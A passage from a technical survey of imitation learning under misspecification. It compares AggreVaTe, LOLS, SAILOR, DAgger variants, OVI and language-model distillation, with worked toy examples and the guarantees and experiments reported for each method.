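*Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives a related example for behaviour cloning. A demonstrator chooses among numbered actions and prefers the lowest-numbered and highest-numbered ones. In each of the learner's policies, the probabilities either only rise or only fall as the action number increases, so every policy in the class is far from the demonstrator's. The task is simple, because the reward depends on the action through one unknown number. The paper leaves open whether an analysis of behaviour cloning could use such structure to give a better guarantee.

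More recent work also combines the two approaches. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), for example, adds supervised guidance from demonstrations to an IRL method. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues test learners that cannot follow the demonstrator, but use behaviour cloning and IRL as separate baselines. Repeating their blocked-maze experiment with several fixed and decaying weights on a behaviour-cloning term would directly test whether that term keeps the learner at the blocked corridor.

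## Searching for corrections around the learner's own behaviour: LOLS and SAILOR

A learner that cannot copy the demonstrator will end up in states that no recording covers. Another family of methods searches for improvements from the states the learner reaches. The learner acts for part of an episode, tries something different, and compares the results. Practice therefore never begins in a state the learner cannot reach, and nobody has to place a robot in a recorded pose. But these methods need some way to finish the episode after the change in order to judge it, and they differ mainly in how they do this.

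### AggreVaTe: the demonstrator finishes

DAgger asks the demonstrator to label the states that the learner reaches, and counts every disagreement between the two equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a road beside a cliff. Once the car has driven off the edge, the demonstrator is easy to imitate because it would just keep the wheel straight. A learner trained to minimise disagreement may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

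In the AggreVaTe algorithm (Aggregate Values to Imitate), the learner acts up to a random step and tries an action there, then the demonstrator takes over until the end of the episode. AggreVaTe records the total cost from the tried action onwards, adds it to the data from earlier rounds, and trains a new policy to choose low-cost actions.

With unlimited data and enough rounds, the average loss of the trained policies is at most H·ε_class, where ε_class is how far the best policy in Π falls short of the best action, averaged over the states the learner visits, when the demonstrator finishes every episode. The theorem doesn't require the demonstrator to be in Π. Like policy completeness error, ε_class can itself grow with H.

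AggreVaTe works well for the car that cannot detect the officer. Suppose crashes end the episode, m junctions remain, and the demonstrator takes over after the next one. Driving loses 0.02m points on average and waiting loses 0.098, so a learner that can choose a separate action for each junction drives through the last four and waits at the rest. PSDP, the search that works backwards from the last step, drives through the last five, but their scores differ by only 0.002 points.

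AggreVaTe does less well on the two-road example, and Ross and Bagnell describe nearly the same case as a limitation of their method. The demonstrator earns 1 by the mountain road and 0.9 by the valley road, so AggreVaTe trains the learner to take the mountain road, where the learner earns 0.6. More data would not help, because the recorded values already correctly measure what the demonstrator would earn.

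AggreVaTe also takes a lot of the demonstrator's time, because each data point may require a whole episode, whereas DAgger can collect a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe only for refinement. They prove theorems about AggreVaTe but report no experiments with it.

They also analyse the reverse arrangement, in which practice starts from supplied states and the learner finishes. They suggest it for cases where no policy in the class is as good as the demonstrator. The guarantee allows a loss of H·Q_max·D relative to any chosen policy in Π, where H is the number of steps, Q_max is the largest possible remaining cost, and D is the average distance between the supplied states and those the chosen policy visits. If H and Q_max are both 100, D must be below 0.0001 to keep this term under 1 point.

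### LOLS: sometimes the learner finishes

In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) wanted a method that still works when the demonstrator is poor. Their setting is structured prediction, where a program builds an answer through a series of choices, such as labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The demonstrator is also a program and can take over at any point, and during training the algorithm can compute the loss of any finished answer. An imitation learner with only recordings has neither advantage.

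LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search) goes through the decisions in each training example. The learner makes all the decisions before the current one (the roll-in). LOLS then tries every available action and, after each one, completes the rest of the example (the roll-out). The demonstrator does the roll-out with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. The learner then trains on how much worse each action turned out than the best one. A sentence with 20 decisions and three actions at each takes 60 roll-outs.

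Chang and colleagues give counterexamples to the simpler choices. In one, the learner's features do not distinguish two actions, so it picks at random and half the time reaches a state the demonstrator never visits. If the demonstrator does the roll-in, the learner never trains in that state, so its training regret can be zero while its real loss is large.

In another case, the demonstrator does every roll-out, which makes one action look slightly worse than the alternative. But switching to that action would be far better if the learner itself continued from there.

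The mixed roll-out can solve the two-road problem. With β = 0.5, the mountain road's estimated value is 0.8, halfway between the demonstrator's 1 and the learner's 0.6. If the learner already turns left at the fork, the valley road's value is 0.9, so LOLS chooses the valley. With β above 0.75, it would choose the mountain.

### Local optimality and its limits

A policy is locally optimal if changing any one of its decisions, and otherwise following the same policy, never improves the result. Let L(π) be the expected loss of policy π. For the average policy π̄ that LOLS produces over N examples, Chang and colleagues prove that

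β·[L(π̄) − L(π_E)] + (1 − β)·(sum over h = 1, …, H of G_h) ≤ H·δ_N.

G_h is the largest reduction in loss that a policy in Π can achieve by making the decision at step h only. The error δ_N includes the classifier's regret and the error due to the limits of Π. The demonstrator can be arbitrarily bad and need not be in Π.

Suppose β = 0.5 and H·δ_N = 0.05. If the learner's loss equals the demonstrator's, the possible one-step reductions add up to at most 0.1. If the learner's loss is already 0.4 lower, they can add up to 0.5. When δ_N is small, LOLS therefore either does about as well as the demonstrator and is nearly locally optimal, or does much better than the demonstrator. However, δ_N may not be small. Even an unrestricted class can leave an error that more data does not remove, because the best action may depend on whether the demonstrator or the learner finishes the trajectory.

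In the world with crashes, if the car's policy can choose a separate action for each junction, any locally optimal policy is also the best available. This follows from the same backward reasoning as in PSDP.

In the two-road example, local optimality guarantees less. If a learner takes the mountain road and would turn at random at the valley fork, switching roads alone would lower its score. Changing only the turn would have no effect, because the learner never reaches the fork. Its policy is therefore locally optimal, although making both changes would raise its score from 0.6 to 0.9. LOLS can avoid this outcome if its early policies sometimes take the valley road, since it then trains at the fork, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they do.

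Even a local optimum can take exponentially long to reach. Chang and colleagues consider policies that fix a choice of 0 or 1 for each step in advance. The algorithm is given the exact loss of every policy that differs from the current one in one choice, and it repeatedly moves to the best of these. For three steps, they construct losses that force it along the path 000, 001, 011, 111, 110. Each move lowers the loss, and no single change can skip ahead on the path. With H steps, the path's length can be of order 2^H. The lower bound also applies to LOLS, but the construction fails for some losses, such as one that counts wrong labels.

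Chang and colleagues also analyse a version for learners that see the loss of only one answer per example, such as a web page layout judged by one visitor's response. This version occasionally tries a random action at a random step. Its regret scales as (KH)^(2/3)·(log(N|Π|)/N)^(1/3), where K is the number of actions and N the number of examples, plus an error of H·δ_class for the policy class. With two actions, 100 steps and a million policies, reducing the first term to 0.1 requires about 1.4 billion examples, ignoring constants.

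### Poor demonstrators in language tasks

Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on dependency parsing, the task of finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on. They used one optimal demonstrator and two poor ones, and set β to 0.5. The table gives the percentage of words attached to the correct parent, with the roll-in policy named first in each column.

| Demonstrator | Demonstrator / demonstrator | Learner / demonstrator | Learner / mixture (LOLS) | Learner / learner |
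|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.2 | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good only when the choice is obvious | 83.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary legal actions | 68.7 | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

LOLS lost about one point when an arbitrary demonstrator replaced the optimal one, while the method with demonstrator roll-outs lost 15. The method in the last column never uses the demonstrator, so its three values presumably differ only by chance. They vary by 0.7 points, so the 0.2-point gap between the two best methods in the first row is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

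The optimal demonstrator also lies outside the model class, because it uses the correct parse and the learner sees only the sentence. Roll-outs with this demonstrator still worked well, so its extra information did not mislead the learner as it does in the two-road example.

The results on other tasks were less clear. On a network-intrusion dataset, all three kinds of roll-out gave an average cost of 0.266 with learner roll-ins, even with a bad demonstrator. On part-of-speech tagging, LOLS reached 94.13% accuracy, compared with 95.61% for demonstrator roll-outs. Chang and colleagues say that LOLS significantly outperforms SEARN, an older algorithm, on all tasks, but they report a higher tagging accuracy for SEARN, 94.88%.

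*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models and argues that the mixing probability causes theoretical problems. Its version trains with a form of AggreVaTe for a set number of iterations and then switches to reinforcement learning.

### SAILOR: search inside a learned model

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the demonstrator's roll-outs with predictions. Its system, SAILOR, learns a world model, which predicts the situations a sequence of actions will lead to, and a reward model, which scores those situations. It uses both to correct a behaviour-cloned base policy while the robot performs the task.

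At each step, SAILOR chooses an action as follows:

1. The base policy proposes a plan of eight actions. It is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers.
2. A planner draws 256 random corrections and adds each to the plan.
3. The world model predicts what each corrected plan would lead to. A plan's score is the sum of its discounted rewards over eight steps, plus a critic's estimate of the reward after that.
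4. The planner draws new corrections around the best ones and repeats the search, for six rounds in total.
5. The robot takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens and plans again.

This amounts to 1,536 plans and about 12,000 predicted steps for every action, or 2.5 million predicted steps in a 200-step episode. The predictions run in parallel on one GPU. Jain and colleagues do not report the time per action, which an engineer would need to know before using SAILOR on a real robot.

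The reward model learns to score the demonstrator's states higher than the learner's, as in the imitation game. The world model trains on equal amounts of demonstration and learner data, much as HyPE trains its value estimates on both. For the first 20% of practice, the base policy acts with added noise. After that, the whole system acts in rounds of 3,500 steps, and more training follows each round. Every ten rounds, the planner relabels the actions in the 64 most recent episodes, and the base policy learns to imitate them. This is similar to DAgger, except that the planner supplies the labels instead of the demonstrator.

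### Search compared with more demonstrations

Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated manipulation tasks, such as opening a door, standing a peg upright and putting a can and a loaf of bread in separate bins. People provided between 1 and 100 demonstrations per task by remote control. SAILOR also practised in the environment for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps. Training with 500,000 steps took 36 hours on one GPU.

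SAILOR succeeded more often than a diffusion policy cloned from the same demonstrations, on every task and for every number of demonstrations tested. The gap was especially large with few demonstrations. Each measurement used 50 test episodes and three training runs.

On three tasks, the SAILOR paper tested behaviour cloning with up to 200 demonstrations, by its count about ten times as many as SAILOR used. Behaviour cloning's success rate levelled off after about 100 demonstrations and stayed below SAILOR's, so something other than a shortage of data may have limited it. Misspecification could be the cause, since the operator can remember earlier moments while the policy receives only two recent observations. Imperfect training could also produce a plateau, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

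The comparison also leaves out how much practice SAILOR needs. In the task of putting a cereal box in a bin, 200 demonstrations contain at most 30,000 steps, while SAILOR practises for 500,000. A physical robot taking ten actions per second would need about 14 hours of continuous movement and at least 3,300 scene resets to do the same. Whether this is more practical than collecting more demonstrations depends on the robot and on who has to reset the scene.

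Jain and colleagues also compared SAILOR with inverse reinforcement learning that trains the diffusion policy directly, without a world model. This method did not match SAILOR even with five times as much interaction. In separate tests, skipping the initial practice phase, leaving the demonstrations out of the world model's data, and not retraining the base policy each hurt SAILOR's performance.

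| Method | Must the demonstrator be in Π? | What the guarantee measures | Access and interaction | Demonstrators tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreVaTe | No | Cost when the demonstrator finishes, at the learner's states | Demonstrator can take over anywhere; one data point per episode | None |
| LOLS | No | Gap to the demonstrator plus one-step improvements | Known loss and a demonstrator that can take over; H × number of actions roll-outs per example | Programs |
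| SAILOR | No guarantee proved | None | Ordinary episodes; 100,000 to 500,000 steps | People |

All the evidence for SAILOR is experimental. Jain and colleagues say that combining two earlier analyses would give a performance bound, but they don't derive it. One of those analyses, by Ren and colleagues, gives only a weak guarantee if a misspecified learner cannot match the demonstrator on average.

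### What search can correct

Search at run time can produce behaviour that the base policy cannot represent. A small network might be unable to store the right response to every situation, while a planner can work out the response when needed. *World Action Planner* (2026) makes a similar argument about learning many tasks. A planner learns how the environment behaves and which outcomes are good, then finds the best action at run time, while an imitation policy has to encode the choice of action directly. However, the paper's theorems concern transfer between tasks, not a demonstrator outside the model class.

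A planner cannot supply information that the learner's sensors do not provide. Because SAILOR's world model trains on both demonstrations and learner data, it can be too optimistic, just as value estimates trained on such a mixture can. In the world with crashes, suppose half of the model's data comes from the demonstrator and half from a car that always drives. Without the officer's signal, the model estimates a crash chance of about 1% per junction, but the car's true chance is 2%.

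A difference between the demonstrator's body and the learner's can cause the same error. Jain and colleagues' experiments do not test this, because people operated the same robots that later learned the tasks.

SAILOR is most useful when the learner can return to familiar states by a route the demonstrator never showed. For example, suppose a robot closes its gripper next to a cup, a mistake absent from the demonstrations. Opening the gripper and moving it sideways leads back to a state with the cup in hand, which the reward model scores highly. The demonstrations need not include this recovery, as long as the robot can carry it out and the world model predicts it accurately enough.

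The two-road problem is harder for SAILOR, because the valley road appears in no demonstration and the reward model is likely to give it a low score. The planner also searches only small changes to the next eight actions, so it might refine the learner's steering on the mountain without ever evaluating the valley road.

Jain and colleagues have some evidence that the reward model ranks outcomes well within their tasks. They took episodes in which the base policy failed, reset the simulator to a point where success was still possible, and let SAILOR continue. In the examples they show, SAILOR avoided the failure, and the reward model scored its continuation higher than the base policy's.

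They also tested the planner with more candidate corrections, because a larger search is more likely to find a plan that scores well but works badly. Performance improved up to the 256 corrections used in training and did not fall with eight times as many. This suggests that the reward model is reliable on familiar tasks, but the experiment did not test cases where the learner must take a different route from the demonstrator. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026), which selects among futures imagined by a robot model, similarly finds that more candidates help only if the selection is reliable.

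### Work from 2026

*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RECON, which addresses the world model's errors. A cautious policy avoids situations where the model is unreliable, so it collects no data that would improve the model there. RECON therefore trains a second policy to explore unfamiliar states from which the main policy should be able to return to behaviour like the demonstrator's. In a 500-step training episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps and the main policy for 350. After training, only the main policy acts.

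To estimate recoverability, RECON uses its world model to simulate five steps of the main policy from the unfamiliar state. It then checks whether a classifier's score for demonstrator-like behaviour rises above the main policy's usual level. This measures the learner's ability to recover rather than the demonstrator's, which makes it more relevant when their abilities differ. However, the estimate relies on the world model in exactly those states where the model is uncertain.

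Chen and colleagues prove a bound with two terms. The first is the world model's average one-step error in the states the policy actually visits, multiplied by 2γR_max/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, that factor is 19,800, so the error must be below about 0.00005 to keep the term under 1 point. The second term is proportional to the distance between the demonstrator's state-action frequencies and those of the learner in the model. The bound holds even if the demonstrator is outside Π, but this distance may then stay large. Chen and colleagues report better imitation with less interaction across eight simulated control, navigation and manipulation tasks.

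The method in *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also searches at run time, but it learns from the task's true reward. It trains its policy and value estimates only on real transitions, so errors in the world model can lead the robot to try a poor action but do not enter the training data as false outcomes. An imitation learner could use this design, though it would still need to learn its reward.

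*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward and a planning-based learner together, using demonstrations that contain observations but no actions. This could suit a learner whose body differs from the demonstrator's, since it may be able to reach the same outcomes through different actions. *Test-Time Planning for Robust Imitation* applies a design close to SAILOR's to simulated driving on the nuPlan and CARLA benchmarks, and reports that it consistently recovers from situations where the base policy fails.

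## Asking the demonstrator for labels during training

The main alternative to expert resets is to let the learner act from the ordinary start and have the demonstrator label the states it reaches. This takes more of the demonstrator's time, but the labels cover states the learner reaches by making mistakes, which recordings of a competent demonstrator rarely include.

### DAgger

The standard method of this kind is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in the paper that proved the uεH bound. Each round has three steps:

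1. The learner runs its current policy in the environment.
2. The demonstrator labels states from these episodes with its own choice of action.
3. The learner adds the labels to those from all earlier rounds and trains a new policy on the whole set.

The guarantee applies to a policy picked at random from the N policies trained. As Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate it, the loss is at most

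u·H·(ε_N + regret/N).

Here u is recoverability, the most one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator then takes over. ε_N is the lowest disagreement rate that any single policy in Π achieves on the states from all N rounds together. The regret is the sum of the trained policies' disagreement rates, each on its own states, minus N·ε_N. The bound follows from the earlier one because each policy loses at most uH times its own disagreement rate, and these rates average ε_N + regret/N.

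If the demonstrator is deterministic and its policy is in Π, ε_N is zero. Otherwise the bound is linear in H only if u and ε_N both stay small as episodes get longer.

In the world with tickets, DAgger makes no difference to the car that cannot detect the officer. The demonstrator labels 98% of junctions "drive" regardless of what the car does, so DAgger, like behaviour cloning, selects driving everywhere. With u = 1 and ε_N = 0.02, the bound equals the actual loss of 2 points.

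Labels help when a mistake leads somewhere the recordings don't cover. Suppose driving through a "stop" signal takes the car into a side street, where it earns nothing until it turns back. A cloned policy that keeps going straight there loses 57.5 points on average. With DAgger, the demonstrator labels the side street "turn back" as soon as the car gets there. The trained car still misses every "stop" signal, but each miss now loses only two points, which adds up to about 3.9 points over the episode. The demonstrator is outside the model class in both cases, but the labels remove the part of the loss that the learner could avoid.

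If a missed signal causes a crash, no later action can undo it. At junctions the car reaches intact, 98% of labels are still "drive", so DAgger trains it to drive everywhere, although waiting everywhere would lose far less. Yet if labels in a wreck are easy to match, the car disagrees with the demonstrator at only 0.9% of steps, compared with 2% in the world with tickets, because it spends more than half of an average episode as a wreck. With u = 100, the bound is 87 points.

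In the two-road example, DAgger makes the same mistake as AggreVaTe. The demonstrator can label the valley fork correctly, but it always labels the start with the mountain road.

### Low regret when the class is wrong

Another weakness of the guarantee under misspecification is that ε_N depends on the policies a particular run produces. Li and Zhang acknowledge this and add that the approach does not ensure a globally optimal policy.

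Li and Zhang proved in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) that even the regret may not shrink if the learner picks every round's policy from Π. For any horizon of at least three steps, they construct a task in which the average regret stays above a constant however many rounds the learner runs. Unlike in ordinary online learning, the policy the learner picks in a round determines the states on which the demonstrator judges it in that round.

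A small example with three turns shows how this can happen. The first turn leads into a left-hand or a right-hand district. The demonstrator turns left first, then always turns right in the left-hand district and left in the right-hand one. The class contains only "always left" and "always right". On its own path, "always left" disagrees with the demonstrator at two of the three turns, and "always right" disagrees at all three. But on the states visited over any series of rounds with these policies, one of the two disagrees at no more than half of the turns, because each agrees with the demonstrator in the district where the other ends up. The regret is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round.

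Li and Zhang avoid this problem with mixed policies, which draw a new policy from Π at every step. Drawing one policy for the whole episode would not help, because the learner would still follow one of the two bad policies throughout. A mixed policy that turns left with probability 3/4 at every step disagrees with the demonstrator at half of the turns on average. On the states it visits, both fixed policies also disagree at half of the turns, so the mixed policy has zero regret despite its high error rate.

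With mixed policies, the loss in each round is a linear function of the mixing weights, so the task becomes a well-studied optimisation problem. Li and Zhang give two algorithms for it. To bring the average regret down to ε, LOGGER-M needs on the order of 1/ε² rounds and LOGGER-ME on the order of 1/ε, though both need on the order of 1/ε² labels. Ignoring constants, at ε = 0.01 LOGGER-M needs 10,000 rounds and LOGGER-ME needs 100, a difference that matters if the demonstrator labels states in batches. Both algorithms also need a small set of states that contains, for any two policies in Π, at least one state where they differ. Such sets are known for only a few kinds of policy class.

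Ordinary regret compares the learner with one policy for all rounds. Dynamic regret is stricter and compares the learner in each round with the best policy for that round's states. If dynamic regret is low, the guarantee requires Π to fit the demonstrator only on the states of one policy at a time, which is easier than on all rounds together. The mixed policy above has zero dynamic regret and takes only a few lines of algebra to find. But Li and Zhang show that, under a standard assumption from complexity theory, no efficient algorithm in their framework can keep dynamic regret low in general.

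### Stabilising the learner with random labels

The 2024 paper by Li and Zhang removes the need for a special policy class. Its algorithm, MFTPL-P, instead needs sample states from a distribution that covers the states that every mixed policy visits. A mixed policy can visit a state at most 1/σ times as often as the distribution samples it, and this bound plays the same role as concentrability does for PSDP. The learner uses the sampled states only as training inputs and never has to start an episode from them, so the environment need not be resettable.

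In each round, the learner runs its policy, collects labels from the demonstrator and trains several policies on all the data so far. Each policy's training data also includes a random number of made-up examples, which pair a state from the covering distribution with a random action. The learner then follows one of these policies, chosen at random at every step. The made-up examples make the learner less likely to swing from one extreme policy to another, as it might in the example with two districts.

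To bring the regret part of the loss below ε, MFTPL-P needs on the order of

u²H²·√A·ln|Π| / (ε²·√σ)

labels, where A is the number of actions. For 100 steps, two actions, a million policies, u = 1, σ = 0.1 and ε = 1 point, that is about 620,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A person who took five seconds per label would need about 860 hours. With u = 100, the number is 10,000 times as large. The bound on training runs, which grows with u⁴H⁴/ε⁴, is close to 10^12 even for u = 1. The term u·H·ε_N comes on top, and no number of labels reduces it below what the class allows.

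Li and Zhang compare the growth rate u²H²/ε² with H⁴/ε² for behaviour cloning, so the advantage disappears if u is as large as H. Foster and colleagues' analysis gives behaviour cloning a much better rate, but only when the model class contains the demonstrator.

The experiments used far less computation, with 25 policies per round and 50 labels. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning for four simulated locomotion tasks. In one set of runs, the learner was a linear model that could not represent the demonstrator's neural network. Adding a moderate number of made-up examples usually improved on DAgger, but adding more lowered performance again. The covering states came from ten earlier runs of DAgger, which Li and Zhang concede gave their method an unfair advantage. States drawn uniformly from the state space worked less well.

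Bootstrap-DAgger, a practical variant, needs no covering states. It trains several policies, each on a random resample of the labels, and averages their actions. With five policies, it did better than DAgger and behaviour cloning in every setting except a realizable version of Hopper, where DAgger matched it. The gaps were clearest when the learner's network was too small to copy the demonstrator. Bootstrap-DAgger took about twice as long to run as DAgger.

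To find out why Bootstrap-DAgger worked, Li and Zhang swapped its training data with DAgger's on Ant and Hopper. A single policy trained on Bootstrap-DAgger's labels did as well as Bootstrap-DAgger, while five averaged policies trained on DAgger's labels did no better than DAgger. The benefit therefore came from the states on which the learner asked for labels. With very small networks, averaging may also help by producing behaviour that no single network can represent.

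### A limit that appears in a single step

In all of these guarantees, misspecification appears as an error rate multiplied by the horizon. Zhang and colleagues show that it causes a separate problem even when an episode has only one step.

They began with language models that could represent their demonstrator. For each of three tasks, an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, they trained a base model by reinforcement learning and used the result as the demonstrator. They then trained the original base model to imitate it in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on the demonstrator's answers. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the learner writes its own answers and training favours those to which the demonstrator also gives a high probability. Fine-tuning matched the demonstrator on all three tasks, and distillation was neither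 more accurate nor faster.

Fine-tuning fell well short when the demonstrator was outside the class. For the GSM8K school mathematics problems, this demonstrator was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves over 95% of them. The learner's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also dropped by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 points for the realizable demonstrator. Zhang and colleagues did not test distillation from these unrealizable demonstrators in this comparison, and rely on earlier work for the claim that distillation does better than fine-tuning in this setting. Text from a very different model may be harder to learn from for reasons other than realizability.

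The theorem isolates the cause, and a variant of the two-road example has the same structure. Suppose the learner's car cannot use the mountain road, and the demonstrator takes the valley road on only one trip in 100. Each trip is a single choice among three routes, where the mountain road and the left valley branch earn 1 and the right valley branch earns 0. With 100 recorded trips, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows the valley road, and the learner must then guess between the two valley branches. This can happen even though the demonstrator is perfect, the class contains a perfect policy (always take the left branch), and errors cannot compound because each trip has only one choice.

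Let C be the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy in Π to its probability under the demonstrator. In the example, C is 100. Zhang and colleagues prove that any method using only N recorded answers loses on the order of C·log|Π|/N on some tasks, capped at a constant. With 1,000 policies, 1,000 recordings and constants left out, this is 0.69 for C = 100 and 0.007 for C = 1, the value when the class contains the demonstrator. This lower bound also applies to the ρ-estimator, the best method Rohatgi and colleagues found for getting close to the demonstrator. Getting close to the demonstrator helps little here because every route open to the learner is far from what the demonstrator usually does.

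The growth of error with the horizon is therefore only part of the misspecification problem. Recordings can also consist mostly of behaviour that the learner cannot use, even when tasks are short.

### When the demonstrator's answer is useful

Asking the demonstrator can remove this limit. Suppose the learner proposes each valley route and the demonstrator returns its probability of choosing that route. The answers are 0.01 for left and 0 for right, so two queries are enough. But if the demonstrator never used the valley road, both answers would be 0 and the queries would give the learner no new information.

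Zhang and colleagues state a general condition for useful feedback. Let the demonstrator's score for an answer y to a prompt x be some function of its probability, such as the logarithm. They write this score as

α·r(x, y) + h(x, y) + b(x),

where r is the true reward, α > 0 measures how strongly the score follows it, b depends only on the prompt, and h contains the demonstrator's other preferences. This can always be done. The condition concerns the policies in Π whose average score is within ε of the best. Among these, h may favour no policy over the best realizable one by more than δ. The learner then earns at most (ε + δ)/α less than the best policy in Π.

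They illustrate the condition with policies that choose a point on a plane. The horizontal coordinate is style, the vertical coordinate is correctness, and any point with correctness of at least 0 earns a reward of 1. The demonstrator's choices are scattered around style −2 and correctness 2. In one class of learners, average style is fixed at 0 but average correctness can take any value. Distillation gives this learner an average correctness of 2 and an average reward of 0.977. In the other class, average style and average correctness must be equal. The learner gets closest to the demonstrator when both are 0, which earns an average reward of 0.5, although it could earn nearly 1 by raising both. The second class fails the condition because moving its policies toward the demonstrator's style reduces their correctness.

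Asking for labels also requires a reasonable starting policy. In Zhang and colleagues' bound, the number of queries depends on how often the learner's base policy tries the right answer. A car that picks a valley branch at random tries the left branch half the time, whereas the demonstrator takes it once in 100 trips. A language model that almost never produces a correct solution would not have this advantage.

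One experiment tested the condition on real models by distilling two demonstrators with 7 billion parameters separately into the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The learner's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, averaged over three runs, rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with one demonstrator and to 27.1% with the other. The estimated value of (ε + δ)/α was much smaller for the demonstrator that raised accuracy more, as the theorem would suggest. But the estimate uses the correct answers and 162 saved versions of the trained learners, so it explains the difference only after training, and an engineer without a reward could not use it to choose a demonstrator beforehand.

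### Learning the demonstrator's values

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) present OVI, an algorithm that assumes a class of value functions contains Q, the expected remaining reward after each action if the demonstrator then takes over. OVI does not need a policy class that contains the demonstrator.

The value function Q can be much simpler than the demonstrator's policy. Suppose a driver has two equally good lanes at each of 100 junctions and picks one by habit. To copy these habits, a learner must choose among 2^100 possible policies, but a single Q that rates both lanes equally is correct for all of them.

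OVI trains a separate policy for each step, starting with the first. It runs the policies for earlier steps to reach step h, then queries the demonstrator for its action in the states reached. Training at that step is a game between two players. One picks the value function under which the demonstrator's actions most outscore the learner's, and the other shifts the learner's policy towards actions with higher values. After many rounds, OVI averages the learner's policies and moves on to step h + 1. PSDP works backwards from the last step, but OVI works forwards because the states at a step depend only on earlier choices, so they stay fixed while it trains that step.

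With enough labels, OVI can make the loss as small as desired. It needs on the order of H⁵·Q_max⁴·log(A)·log(|Q|/δ)/ε⁴ labels, where Q_max is the largest total reward, |Q| the number of candidate value functions and δ the probability of failure. With 100 steps, two actions, 1,000 candidates, a total reward of at most 1, δ = 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.1, it needs about 7 × 10^14 labels. A variant needs about a billion labels but as many practice rollouts as OVI.

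Viano and colleagues also prove that recordings cannot replace the labels. They construct two-step tasks with only two candidate value functions in which every offline method needs on the order of X/ε recordings, where X is the number of states. A learner may match the demonstrator's score by visiting different states, where no recording shows what to do next. Having a class that contains the true reward is an even weaker condition. A learner that knows the reward exactly and can ask for labels may still need on the order of X/ε rounds, because the reward does not show which actions lead to the rewarding states.

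In experiments on four small control tasks, the demonstrator was a trained network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. DAgger and behaviour cloning both did well with 64 units, but their scores fell as the networks shrank. A simplified version of OVI that shares one policy across steps had the best scores at every width. Each score is an average over 50 runs, with ten recorded episodes for the offline methods and ten rounds of labels for the others.

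OVI would not help the car that cannot detect the officer. The value of driving depends on whether the officer is signaling it to stop, so a value function without access to the signal cannot be correct either. OVI helps a learner that lacks the capacity to copy details that don't affect the reward, but it does not fix misspecification caused by missing information.

| Method | What the class must contain | Error that the guarantee measures | Labels or queries | Demonstrators tested |
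|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Nothing, but ε_N remains | Disagreement at the learner's states, times uH | Labels in every round | Trained policies |
| MFTPL-P | Nothing, but ε_N remains | The same | Order u²H²/ε², plus covering states | Trained policies |
| On-policy distillation | Nothing, if the score condition holds | Reward relative to the best policy in Π | Probabilities for the learner's answers | Trained language models |
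| OVI | The demonstrator's value function | Reward relative to the demonstrator | Order H⁵Q_max⁴/ε⁴ | Trained policies |

All four need ordinary episodes and none needs resets.

### Stopping when imitation is unreliable

A learner that cannot ask for labels during training might still hand over control when it is likely to go wrong. *Learning When to Stop* proposes this for a learner that moves to a new environment. The learner has complete recordings from the old environment, but only the states, without actions, from the demonstrator's episodes in the new one. It chooses a base policy and a small committee of other policies that fit the recordings about equally well. It follows the base policy until a committee member would act differently, then stops.

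When the demonstrator is outside the class, the guarantee depends on Δ, the trajectory distance between the demonstrator and the best policy in Π, taken in whichever environment it is larger. With unlimited data and a suitable committee, the stopping rate in the old environment and the loss before stopping in the new one, measured as a share of the largest possible cost, are both of order √Δ. For Δ = 0.01 and a committee of ten, each bound is 21%. The bounds do not cover what happens after the learner stops, so somebody has to be ready to take over.

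For the car that drives everywhere, Δ is 0.87 and the guarantee is vacuous. The committee could not help anyway, because its members come from the same class and cannot detect the officer, so none would disagree specifically at "stop" signals.

In a small test with a simulated lunar lander, a committee of three rarely stopped the learner in the original environment but did so much more often after wind was added. The test used a heuristic to choose the committee, and it covered a change of environment rather than a learner too limited to copy its demonstrator.
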